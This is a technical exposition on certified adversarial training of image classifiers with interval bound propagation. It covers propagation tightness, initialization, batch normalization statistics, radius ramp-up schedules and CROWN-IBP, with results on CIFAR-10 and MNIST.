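An interval can be wide because the network's output really varies that much, or because IBP overestimates the variation. Mao and colleagues, in their study of why IBP training works, distinguish these two causes using *propagation tightness*, the width of the smallest correct output box divided by the width of the box IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means almost all of the width is overestimation. In the earlier example of eight 45-degree rotations, the tightness is 1/16.

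For most networks the smallest correct box is impractical to compute, but for *deep linear networks* it is easy. These have several layers of weights but no ReLUs, so they compute W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. Mao and colleagues prove that, for an input box with half-widths r, the output half-widths are

- |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| r for the smallest correct box
- |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| r for the IBP box.

Both boxes have the same centre. They differ only in whether the absolute values are taken before or after multiplying the matrices. Multiplying first lets positive and negative contributions cancel, but IBP takes the absolute values first, which prevents this.

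Suppose two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. If each input can move by 0.1, the output can move by 0.2. IBP gives each hidden neuron a half-width of 0.2 and adds them to get 0.4, so the tightness is 0.5. If the hidden weights were ten times as large, the output's true half-width would be 2 and its IBP half-width would be 4, so the tightness would still be 0.5.

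The same holds in general, because scaling any layer multiplies both half-widths by the same factor. Mao and colleagues point out that IBP initialization therefore has no effect on tightness. It controls the absolute width of the intervals.

An initialization would have to change the pattern of the weights, not their scale, to make the starting bounds more precise. For instance, IBP is exact for a deep linear network if every weight is non-negative, because nothing cancels, but Mao and colleagues note that such networks are much less expressive and perform worse. Setting most weights to zero would also help, because each neuron would add up fewer terms.

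### How width and depth affect tightness

With random Gaussian weights, tightness depends on the shape of the network. For a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues compare the average widths of the two boxes and get

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)), so making the hidden layer four times as wide halves the tightness. With 500 hidden neurons, about the size of CNN-7's fully connected layer, it is 0.056.

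Adding ReLUs raises the tightness by a factor of about √2, to √(π/d), because about half the neurons are inactive for any image and contribute nothing to either box. The clean signal also shrinks by a factor of √(π/d) under IBP initialization, because both quantities depend on how much of a sum with random signs cancels. For convolutional layers the formula is only a rough guide, since fewer paths connect each pixel to each neuron.

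Depth reduces tightness more than width does. For a linear network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, the tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Tightness therefore falls polynomially with width but exponentially with depth, whatever the variance of the weights.

Mao and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the width and depth of CNN-7 at initialization. In networks that used IBP initialization, the certified loss hardly changed with width and fell slightly with depth, while the tightness dropped by orders of magnitude. A certified loss close to 2.30 at the first step is therefore no evidence that the bounds are precise.

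### How training changes tightness

IBP training can make the bounds precise even though they start very loose. Shrinking the weights narrows the intervals but weakens the signal that separates the classes. Removing cancellation narrows the IBP box without weakening that signal, so training favors it. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. Their theorem assumes, roughly, that changing the weights affects the IBP box proportionally more than the smallest correct box. Then a small gradient step on the extra loss caused by the perturbation does not lower the tightness, and generally raises it.

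For ReLU networks, tightness is measured around individual images, treating each neuron as active or inactive according to its state at that image. In checks against an exact solver, this approximation had an error of about 2% or less. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT trains without interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The certified accuracies for both methods come from earlier publications.

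| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, IBP training makes the IBP bounds almost exact, but it lowers clean accuracy to 42.2%, compared with 69.3% for PGD training. Exact bounds severely limit the weights, because all paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

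High tightness does not always justify that trade-off. At 2/255, IBP has by far the highest tightness in the table and the lowest certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* reports that the best certified models at a small radius had a tightness close to zero. A complete verifier can certify such networks even though IBP cannot, but it helps much less at larger radii, where the precision of IBP's bounds matters more.

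Tightness also helps explain why CNN-7 has seven layers. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and IBP certified the most training images with seven. Widening the networks kept helping from half to 16 times the standard width, with diminishing returns. The effect on test images was small. Doubling the width of CNN-7 raised the certified accuracy of IBP training from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255, but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

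### How much the choice matters

The clearest comparison between standard initializations comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained CNN-7 with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for 160 epochs. Certified accuracy averaged 32.99% with the PyTorch default and 31.93% with Kaiming weights. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 points for both, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also tried the orthogonal weights that Gowal and colleagues had used and saw no improvement over the default.

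Both results fit the theory, since orthogonal and Kaiming weights have higher gains than the default. But IBP initialization did not raise certified accuracy by itself on this test, although cutting the gain from 45 to 1 should help far more than going from 102 to 45 if only the gain mattered. The shrinking signal is one likely reason. Another is that batch normalization cancels much of the effect of weight scale in these networks.

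The benefit seems to be larger in deeper networks. Standard weights make the bounds explode more severely in ResNeXt, a residual network with parallel branches, than in CNN-7. When Shi and colleagues trained a ResNeXt on TinyImageNet, IBP initialization raised certified accuracy on the training images, especially in the early epochs. They give this result only as a training curve, which does not show how much of the benefit carries over to test images. With CROWN-IBP, the initialization made no significant difference, probably because that method already uses tighter bounds early in training.

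De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, show how quickly the problem grows with depth. They measured the certified loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 24/255:

| Network | Certified loss before training |
|---|---|
| CNN-5 (five layers) | 11,000 |
| CNN-7 | 870,000 |
| PreActResNet18 (18-layer residual network) | 22,000,000,000,000,000 |

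Pure IBP failed to train the residual network under a short schedule with no warm-up, ramp-up or gradient clipping. MTL-IBP, which adds the certified loss to an adversarial one, was hardly easier to use. Without a ramp-up, the certified loss could have a coefficient of at most 10⁻¹⁵, because larger coefficients caused numerical errors or a constant classifier.

A different loss function, Exp-IBP, worked better with the exploded bounds. It multiplies the two losses after raising each to a power, adversarial loss^(1 − α) × certified loss^α. With α = 0.1, a certified loss of 10¹⁷ contributes a factor of only about 50. De Palma and colleagues saw the certified loss fall from more than 10¹⁷ to 2.67 between the first and second epochs, and IBP could then certify almost 20% of the validation images at 8/255. A network can therefore recover from a very bad start if the loss function keeps the gradients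 manageable. Almost 20% is still well below the roughly 35% that CNN-7 reaches with IBP training, although CNN-7 had a much longer schedule.

No later initialization appears to have replaced the 2021 IBP initialization. Mao and colleagues call it the de facto standard for IBP-based training, and Kaulen and colleagues reported in 2026 that all recent work uses it. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the optimizer, the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the penalty weights, but they started every network from IBP initialization, so they did not test whether another initialization would do better once everything else is tuned.

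## Where to put batch normalization and which statistics to use

Batch normalization restores the clean signal, which shrinks at every layer under IBP initialization. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Certified training applies the same steps to both ends of the neuron's interval.

### What normalization does to an interval

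Let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's clean values over the batch, γ the learned scale and β the learned shift. A value h becomes γ(h − μ)/s + β. An interval with centre c and half-width r becomes an interval with

- centre γ(c − μ)/s + β
- half-width |γ|r/s.

With μ and s held constant, batch normalization is an affine layer in which each output depends on a single input, so no contributions can cancel and the interval rules add no looseness. If γ is negative, the lower and upper bounds swap places. After training, μ, s, γ and β can be merged into the preceding layer, whose weights become γW/s, leaving an ordinary ReLU network to verify.

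In a convolutional layer, all positions of a filter share one mean and one standard deviation. With a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, batch normalization computes these statistics from 131,072 values per filter in CNN-7's first layer, but from only 128 values per neuron in the fully connected layer.

Batch normalization can make a switched-off neuron unstable again. In the two-neuron network from earlier, lowering the bias of h₂ to −0.6 gave it an interval from −0.8 to 0, which switched it off. Suppose its clean values over the batch have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With the starting values γ = 1 and β = 0, normalization turns the interval into −1 to 1, so the neuron is unstable again. The bias no longer has any effect, because changing it shifts the mean by the same amount.

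The normalized clean values average zero, so unless they are all equal, at least one is positive. A neuron can therefore be dead only because of its learned scale and shift. Training can lower the shift β, but with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0005, lowering it by one standard deviation takes about 2,000 steps, or five epochs on CIFAR-10.

Shi and colleagues' description of normalization as moving the centre of the bounds to zero is accurate only for narrow intervals, because the mean is computed from clean values, not interval midpoints. If a neuron has a clean value of 0 and an interval from −1 to 1, the ReLU leaves the clean value at 0 but changes the interval to 0 to 1, with its midpoint at 0.5. The next layer adds up thousands of such offsets, so its intervals can be off-centre even when its clean values average zero.

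Normalization also makes it harder to lower the certified loss by shrinking the network's outputs. Halving all the weights of a normalized layer also halves s, so the normalized interval doesn't change. To narrow it, training has to increase the spread of the clean values relative to the interval width, by finding weights that respond more to differences between images than to perturbations.

### Why every hidden layer needs it

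Batch normalization has to come between the affine layer and the ReLU, because it affects a neuron's state only if it is applied before the ReLU. Earlier work on certified training used it in some layers of some models. The version of CNN-7 that Shi and colleagues took from earlier work normalized the five convolutional layers but not the hidden fully connected layer.

Leaving that layer unnormalized is a bad choice because it widens the intervals more than any other, and training can then collapse the network to a constant classifier just by lowering the layer's 512 biases. In the 160-epoch runs of Shi and colleagues, nearly all the benefit of normalization appeared only after they added it to this layer.

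The output layer is not normalized. It has no ReLU, so there are no neuron states to balance, and normalizing it would give each class's logit a fixed spread over the batch before the learned scale is applied.

### Centring and scaling tested separately

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation could help for different reasons, so Shi and colleagues tested each alone. They trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for 160 epochs.

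| Normalization | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4% | 90.6% | 42.64% | 30.09% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 44.64% | 31.93% |
| Scaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 45.59% | 32.22% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Centring adds 1.8 points of certified accuracy and scaling adds 2.1. The 0.3-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Together they add 4.3 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Clean accuracy also rises, by 5.6 points.

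Scaling alone kept more neurons active than centring did, although the effect of centring is easier to explain. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling makes the network easier to optimize overall, which leaves less to gain from switching neurons off. Scaling may also help by keeping the clean values large relative to one optimizer step. Without it, the signal in deep layers can be so small that a few updates to a bias push a neuron to the same side of zero for every image.

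The last row has the same accuracies as the complete method, so all four networks probably also used IBP initialization and the penalties on loose bounds and inactive neurons. Some of the 4.3 points may therefore come from normalization making the penalties more effective.

The share of active neurons and the certified accuracy rise together in the table, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. *CTBENCH* found that on MNIST at radius 0.1, clean images activated fewer neurons in MTL-IBP networks than in IBP networks, yet the MTL-IBP networks had higher clean and certified accuracy. Normalization also helps CROWN-IBP, even though CROWN-IBP has less of a bias towards switching neurons off because its bounds are tight for active neurons as well as inactive ones. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues at 8/255, adding normalization raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy from 31.98%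 to 33.07%. With loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of every logit difference, it rose from 23.89% to 31.2%. Balancing neuron states is probably only part of what normalization does.

### Normalization cancels the scale of the initial weights

Multiplying all the weights in a normalized layer by a positive number k also multiplies the clean values, their mean, their standard deviation and the interval bounds by k. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor. The layer's output on the first forward pass is therefore the same for any weight scale, which seems to make IBP initialization pointless.

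We can directly calculate how much the intervals grow in a layer with n independent inputs and Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ. We assume the inputs followed a standard normal distribution before the ReLU, so their standard deviation after it is 0.58.

1. **The interval.** By the difference gain formula, the average width grows by a factor of 0.40nσ.
2. **The clean signal.** The standard deviation over the batch is 0.58σ√n.
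3. **After normalization.** Dividing the first by the second gives a growth factor of about 0.68√n, whatever the value of σ.

In the fully connected layer, the factor is about 124 instead of the 1 that IBP initialization was designed to give. Over CNN-7's six normalized layers, the same calculation gives a total growth factor of roughly 70 million with IBP initialization and 120 million with the PyTorch default. The remaining difference comes from the shapes of the two distributions, Gaussian and uniform, not their scale.

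Scale still matters in the output layer, which has no normalization after it. IBP initialization makes its weights 5.7 times smaller on average than the default does, so the logits and their intervals also start 5.7 times smaller. Scale also has a small effect in the normalized fully connected layer, because PyTorch adds 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The clean variance there is only about 0.00007 under IBP initialization, so this constant makes the normalized values about 7% smaller.

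### Why small weights may still help

Shi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that normalization may weaken the effect of their initialization. To see whether any effect remained, they trained the fully normalized CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the natural logarithm of the total growth in interval width during the first epochs.

| Epoch | Log growth, default weights | Log growth, IBP initialization | Ratio of the widths |
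|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.29 | 11.56 | 113 |
| 3 | 13.08 | 11.97 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 11.90 | 11.24 | 1.9 |

In the first epoch, interval widths grew 12-million-fold with default weights and about 105,000-fold with IBP initialization, which is still very far from a constant width. By the fourth epoch, the two figures differed by less than a factor of two, so the initialization gives training a head start of about three epochs.

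If the two networks start out almost equal, the gap has to come from training. One possible reason is that small weights change faster relative to their size, but this is an inference that Shi and colleagues did not test. The table compares Adam's first step, about 0.0005 for every weight, with the standard deviation of the initial weights.

| CNN-7 layer | First step ÷ default σ | First step ÷ IBP σ |
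|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Convolutions 2 and 3 | 2% | 11% |
| Convolutions 4 and 5 | 3% | 23% |
| Fully connected | 16% | 650% |

With IBP initialization, the first training step practically replaces the fully connected layer's random weights with a pattern learned from the images. Batch normalization divides the interval width by the spread of the layer's clean outputs, so a larger spread leaves a narrower interval. With random weights, the spread grows only like √n. When the weights follow a pattern that occurs in the images, the clean contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the spread can grow almost like n, as the interval width does.

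Some of the 113-fold gap may also come from where the width was measured. Shi and colleagues use separate symbols for the width before and after normalization, and label these results with the symbol for the width before it. If they did measure the last hidden layer before its normalization, that layer's smaller weights alone would make the figure about 45 times lower at the start without tightening any later bound, so the gap would be weaker evidence than it looks. Measuring at the logits, or after the last normalization, would settle this.

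### Which images supply the statistics

A normalized network is a different function for each choice of μ and s. Ordinary training uses *batch statistics* for them, computed from the current batch. Testing usually uses *running statistics*, which are averages updated after every training batch.

Certified training raises a further question, because each image comes with a box of perturbed versions and sometimes also with an attacked version. Published methods answer it in different ways:

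- Shi and colleagues take the statistics from clean images only. According to Kaulen and colleagues, so does the original version of SABR.
- *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which introduced MTL-IBP, takes the statistics for the interval bounds from the attacked images. For testing, De Palma and colleagues use statistics gathered from both clean and attacked images.
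- *CTBENCH* takes one set of statistics from each clean batch and uses it for everything in that training step, including the attack. For testing, it uses population statistics, calculated over the whole dataset with the final weights, because running statistics lag behind.

Plain IBP training uses no attacks, so clean statistics are the obvious choice. The choice is less clear for MTL-IBP, whose loss combines a certified part with an adversarial part. The certified loss is an upper bound on the adversarial loss only if both are computed for the same function. If the network were normalized with attacked images for the adversarial loss and with clean images for the bounds, the attacked logits could fall outside the bounds. De Palma and colleagues avoid this by normalizing both parts with the attacked batch, and *CTBENCH* does so by normalizing both with the clean batch.

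Research on adversarial training suggests that the choice of statistics could matter. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) notes that batch and running statistics usually converge by the end of ordinary training but may not in adversarial training. In networks trained only on attacked images, training with fixed running statistics for the last 10 epochs raised robustness by 3.0%. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports a much larger effect on MNIST, where replacing the stored statistics with batch statistics at test time raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 7% to 69%.

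Certification cannot use that last remedy because the verifier needs fixed statistics. If they came from the test batch, the prediction for one image would depend on the other images in the batch, and a proof about a single image's box would not cover changes to the others. The effects reported in those two papers may also differ in size for certified networks, because certified training has already limited how far a perturbation can change each neuron's value.

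### Two faults in published code

Mao and colleagues found two errors in existing implementations while building *CTBENCH*. They say readers could discover these errors only by studying the code, and they do not name the affected code bases.

**Sub-batch statistics.** When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, it is common to use gradient accumulation, which processes the batch in parts, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once. Without batch normalization, this gives the same update as processing the whole batch together. Batch normalization makes the result depend on how the batch was divided, because each part uses its own mean and standard deviation. Splitting 128 images into four parts of 32 roughly doubles the sampling error of these statistics. For a neuron in the fully connected layer, the typical error in the standard deviation rises from about 6% to about 13%.

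*CTBENCH* instead computes the statistics from the full batch and uses them for every part. The extra forward pass adds little computation compared with a full certified training step. Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 to make full use of their GPUs, although larger batches had lowered performance in their preliminary experiments.

Within one training step, some implementations search for attacks and compute the robust loss with running statistics, but compute the clean loss with batch statistics. If a neuron's value is 0.2 before normalization, a batch mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.5 turn it into 0.4, but a running mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.4 turn it into 0.25. The two losses are therefore computed on different networks, even though the networks share all their weights, and a weighted sum of the losses does not describe either network.

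The mismatch between running and batch statistics is greatest when the weights change quickly. PyTorch starts the running variance at 1 and moves it a tenth of the way towards the current batch's variance at each step. In a fully connected layer with IBP initialization, where the true variance starts at about 0.00007, the running variance would need about 90 steps to fall to that level. Until then, the network in evaluation mode divides this layer's values by far too large a number and gives almost the same output for every image, which makes attacks on it uninformative. One epoch of warm-up on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, which is long enough for the running variance to catch up.

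*CTBENCH* fixes this by setting the statistics once per batch and using them for the attack, the robust loss and the clean loss. According to Mao and colleagues, the fault had prevented training on a mixture of clean and robust loss, so earlier work had to give the robust loss a weight of 1. With the fix, they could tune this weight, and lower values clearly improved both clean and certified accuracy at small radii. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the best weight was 0.7. For plain IBP training, the best weight was 1 in every setting, so only the methods that use attacks benefit from tuning it.

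### How much the choice matters

The effect of these fixes on accuracy is hard to isolate. Mao and colleagues ran IBP training on MNIST at radius 0.3 with the published settings in their corrected code and got a certified accuracy of 93.18%, compared with 93.1% in the literature. But IBP training involves no attack, so this comparison is a weak test of the effect of inconsistent statistics. The published figure was also the best of three runs, while theirs came from one fixed random seed.

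Mao and colleagues also trained a five-layer network with identical settings in their own code and in that of De Palma and colleagues. Certified accuracy was higher in their own code, at 92.49% against 91.45% for MTL-IBP and 92.88% against 81.81% for plain IBP. Plain IBP uses no attacks, so something other than the attack statistics must account for much of its larger gap. Mao and colleagues argue that the effect of the normalization fixes cannot be fully separated from that of tuning, because the fixes make new settings possible.

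As of 2026, no decisive comparison of the different statistics was known. Kaulen and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether the choice makes a decisive difference. They used the same statistics as De Palma and colleagues for SABR and MTL-IBP, and the same as Shi and colleagues for IBP and CROWN-IBP, so the statistics also differ when they compare these two groups of methods. De Palma and colleagues tested different attack types and step sizes, but not different sources for the statistics.

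The choice between clean and attacked statistics is most likely to matter where the intervals are wide. If the statistics in earlier layers are held fixed, an attacked value must stay inside its neuron's interval, so switching from clean to attacked images can move the neuron's batch mean by at most the average distance from the clean value to the farther bound. In networks trained with plain IBP, the intervals are narrow and the choice should matter little. MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 have intervals so wide that IBP certifies none of the test images, so the statistics can differ much more. A useful test would be to train MTL-IBP at that radius with each option, tuning each separately and repeating the runs with several random seeds.

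## Raising the perturbation radius gradually

Training still needs to start with a small radius, even with careful initial weights and batch normalization. Shi and colleagues use both, yet they raise the radius from zero over 10 to 80 epochs in their main experiments. Gowal and colleagues had taken 1,600 epochs to do the same for CIFAR-10. They describe the gradual increase as necessary, whereas their other refinements only improved the results.

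### Why a small radius helps

At a small radius, the certified loss is the ordinary loss plus a mild penalty on wide intervals. Suppose there are two classes, the true class leads by a margin m, and the guaranteed margin shrinks by g for each unit of radius. The certified loss is then ln(1 + exp(−(m − εg))), and for small ε this is approximately

clean loss + ε × g × p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. In the two-neuron example, m is 0.7, g is 4 and p is 0.33, so a radius of 0.01 adds about 0.013 to a clean loss of 0.40. The clean loss still dominates the gradient, so the network learns to tell the classes apart while the penalty slowly lowers g.

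In CNN-7 with PyTorch's default weights and no normalization, the logits' intervals start about 1.7 million times as wide as the pixels' intervals. This ratio, g, has to fall below about 100 for the logits' intervals to be only a few units wide at a radius of 8/255. Ramp-up works if the network tightens its bounds about as fast as the radius grows, because the product of g and the radius then stays moderate. The bounds can tighten quickly while the radius is tiny, as in the 80-fold drop that Shi and colleagues saw within four epochs.

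To measure how consistent training is with a ramp, Gowal and colleagues trained each of their three networks ten times on MNIST at radius 0.4, where no network had learned anything without one. The small network reached a median certified accuracy of 75.06%, and the middle half of its runs fell between 73.37% and 76.90%. The large network reached a median of 83.67%, with the middle half between 83.26% and 84.00%. The ramp therefore lets both networks learn, but the small network's accuracy still varies noticeably from run to run.

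### Linear and smoothed ramps

Let s be the completed fraction of the ramp-up, from 0 to 1, and ε_max the final training radius. Gowal and colleagues use a linear ramp:

ε = s × ε_max.

Shi and colleagues use a smoothed one, the SmoothedScheduler from auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing bounds on neural networks. They describe it only in words: the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. "Exponentially" can't be meant literally, since a radius that starts at exactly zero and grows by a fixed percentage stays at zero. A power of s does fit the description. With a fourth power, and with the two pieces meeting at the same height and slope, the schedule is

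- ε = ε_max × (4s)⁴ / 13 for the first quarter
- ε = ε_max × (16s − 3) / 13 for the rest.

The exponent 4 is an assumption, so anyone reproducing a published run should check it against the library's code. A different exponent changes the radius values but not the general shape of the schedule. When the linear part begins, the radius has reached 1/13 of its final value with an exponent of 4, compared with 1/7 with an exponent of 2.

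The next table compares the two ramps as they raise the radius to 8/255 over 80 epochs. Radii are in units of 1/255, or one colour step.

| Epochs into the ramp | Linear | Smoothed (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 1.85 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 3.08 |
| 60 | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| 80 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The first few epochs matter most. If CNN-7 still had its default weights after one epoch, its logits' intervals would be about 1,350 wide under the linear ramp and about 0.05 wide under the smoothed ramp. With the smoothed ramp, they would stay below 1 for roughly two epochs. The linear ramp therefore passes through the useful range of radii within a few training steps, while the smoothed ramp spends hundreds of steps there.

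The smoothed ramp makes up for its slow start by rising 23% faster than the linear one in its last three quarters. This should be worthwhile, because by then the network has already removed most of the initial explosion. However, Shi and colleagues report no comparison of the two shapes at equal length, so the case for smoothing is based on this reasoning, not on measured accuracy.

### Fading out the clean loss

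Gowal and colleagues change the loss along with the radius. Training starts with κ = 1, which means only the clean loss counts, and κ falls linearly during ramp-up to a final value κ_end:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_end) × s.

They tried final κ values of 0 and 0.5 and kept whichever gave the better result. Early in the ramp, the network is protected by both a small radius and a small weight on the certified loss. If CNN-7's weights were still at their default initialization, its certified loss would be about 720 after 1% of a linear ramp. With a final κ of 0, the certified loss has a weight of only 0.01 at that point, so it contributes about 7 to the total.

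Zhang and colleagues compared three κ schedules on the largest of Gowal and colleagues' architectures. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for plain IBP and for CROWN-IBP, their own method.

| Test setting | κ, start to end | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0 to 0 | 96.55% / 83.81% | 97.16% / 87.26% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1 to 0.5 | 97.88% / 84.63% | 98.18% / 87.41% |
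| MNIST, 0.4 | 1 to 0 | 97.26% / 85.20% | 97.83% / 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 to 0 | 40.59% / 28.78% | 45.98% / 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% / 27.32% | 54.53% / 30.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 to 0 | 41.57% / 29.19% | 44.73% / 32.24% |

Keeping half the weight on the clean loss until the end, rather than letting κ fall to 0, mainly improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raises IBP's clean accuracy by more than nine points and lowers its certified accuracy by about two.

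Comparing the schedules "0 to 0" and "1 to 0" is more informative about stability, because they end with the same loss and differ only during ramp-up. For plain IBP, starting with the clean loss gave higher clean and certified accuracy on both datasets. The gains are small, between 0.4 and 1.4 points, but they suggest that a gentler start produces a better final network. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, leaving out the clean loss worked best, possibly because CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds already make the start gentle.

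Shi and colleagues also leave out the clean loss. With a smoothed ramp, their certified loss is almost the same as the clean loss for several epochs anyway. They add penalties on loose bounds and unbalanced neurons, which fade to zero as the radius reaches its final value.

### Tighter bounds at the start

Gowal and colleagues suggested using tighter but slower bounds in the early stages of training, when IBP's own bounds are at their worst. CROWN-IBP does this. It computes a lower bound on each margin, the true class's lead over another class, in three steps:

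1. **Forward pass.** IBP computes an interval [l, u] for every hidden neuron.
2. **Straight lines.** For each unstable neuron, two lines enclose the ReLU. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), where z is the neuron's input. The lower line is z if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise.
3. **Backward pass.** Starting from the margin, the method substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the pixels. It then takes the lowest value of that function in the box.

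The substitution keeps track of how neurons depend on the same pixels, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.2, h₁ is active and h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so the upper line for h₂ is 0.75h₂ + 0.15. The margin is then at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.25.

Its lowest value in the box is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2. The true minimum is 0.3, and IBP gives −0.1. CROWN-IBP can therefore prove robustness where IBP fails.

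During ramp-up, Zhang and colleagues blend the two bounds before computing the loss:

margin = β × CROWN-IBP margin + (1 − β) × IBP margin.

Both are valid lower bounds, so any weighted average of them is valid too. The weight β falls linearly from 1 to 0 during ramp-up, and the full-radius phase is pure IBP training. Shi and colleagues instead tie the weight directly to the radius, as β = 1 − ε/ε_max, so a smoothed ramp keeps more weight on the tighter bound for longer, with β still about 0.62 halfway through.

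CROWN-IBP takes far less computation than ordinary CROWN, which repeats the backward pass for every hidden neuron. It needs that pass only for the margins, so the computation grows with the number of classes. Loss fusion removes that dependence. Shi and colleagues measured 78.5 seconds per ramp-up epoch for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, training CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.8 seconds for IBP. Once β reaches 0, CROWN-IBP and IBP take the same time.

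#### Why training returns to IBP

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on linear bounds restricts the weights too much at large radii, which would explain why training drops these bounds as the radius grows. Linear bounds are also not always tighter than IBP's. On a four-layer network trained with IBP at 8/255, IBP certified 26.66% of CIFAR-10 test images and CROWN only 17.32%. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the figures were 83.24% and 0.43%. One reason is that the lower line z drops below zero for an unstable neuron, while IBP's lower bound uses the fact that a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

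At small radii, keeping the linear bound throughout training can improve certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues reached 53.97% by holding β at 1 throughout, compared with 44.79% for IBP with the same κ schedule. Shi and colleagues obtained 56.39% with CNN-7 when they kept the linear bound to the end, but only 39.56% when they also used loss fusion. With loss fusion and a return to IBP, they reached 51.72%. The best choice of β therefore depends on the radius and on whether training uses loss fusion.

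#### How well it stabilizes training

Zhang and colleagues tested stability by training eight medium-sized networks on each dataset, varying the ramp length from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP at every length. Because the comparison covers several architectures, it is stronger evidence than a result from one well-tuned network.

CROWN-IBP's advantage over plain IBP has since shrunk. In Shi and colleagues' fully normalized networks at 8/255, CROWN-IBP without loss fusion barely beat plain IBP, at 33.07% against 32.99%. With loss fusion, it averaged only 30.33%. Normalization seems to provide much of the benefit that the tighter bounds once did, with less computation.

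### From 3,200 epochs to 160

The early schedules were long. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, including 160 of warm-up and 1,600 of ramp-up. Zhang and colleagues also used 3,200. Xu and colleagues, who introduced loss fusion in 2020, needed 2,000, and the radius was zero or rising for the first 900. Shi and colleagues then cut the total to 160 or 70 epochs.

The table lists certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, computed with IBP's own bounds. The computing times are those that Shi and colleagues collected or measured, multiplied by the number of GPUs. Times for the 70-epoch runs are calculated from their times per epoch.

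| Method | Total epochs | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 26.48% | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 33.06% | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 33.38% | 58 |
| IBP with full normalization, Shi and colleagues | 70 | 30.12% | 1.1 |
| IBP with full normalization, Shi and colleagues | 160 | 32.99% | 2.4 |
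| Complete method, Shi and colleagues | 70 | 31.19% | 1.1 |
| Complete method, Shi and colleagues | 160 | 34.42% | 2.6 |

Gowal and colleagues published 31.56% for this test instead of 26.48% because their network used an extra adversarial loss based on PGD, as they told Zhang and colleagues directly. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 26.48% with IBP's bounds and 27.09% with an exact solver. The fair comparison for plain IBP is 26.48%.

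Counting epochs also exaggerates how much shorter training has become. Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,600 images, so their 3,200 epochs came to 100,000 optimizer steps, half of them in the ramp. Shi and colleagues used batches of 128, so their 160 epochs came to about 62,600 steps, again half of them in the ramp. The number of images processed fell by 95%, mostly because the batches were smaller, while the number of steps fell by little more than a third.

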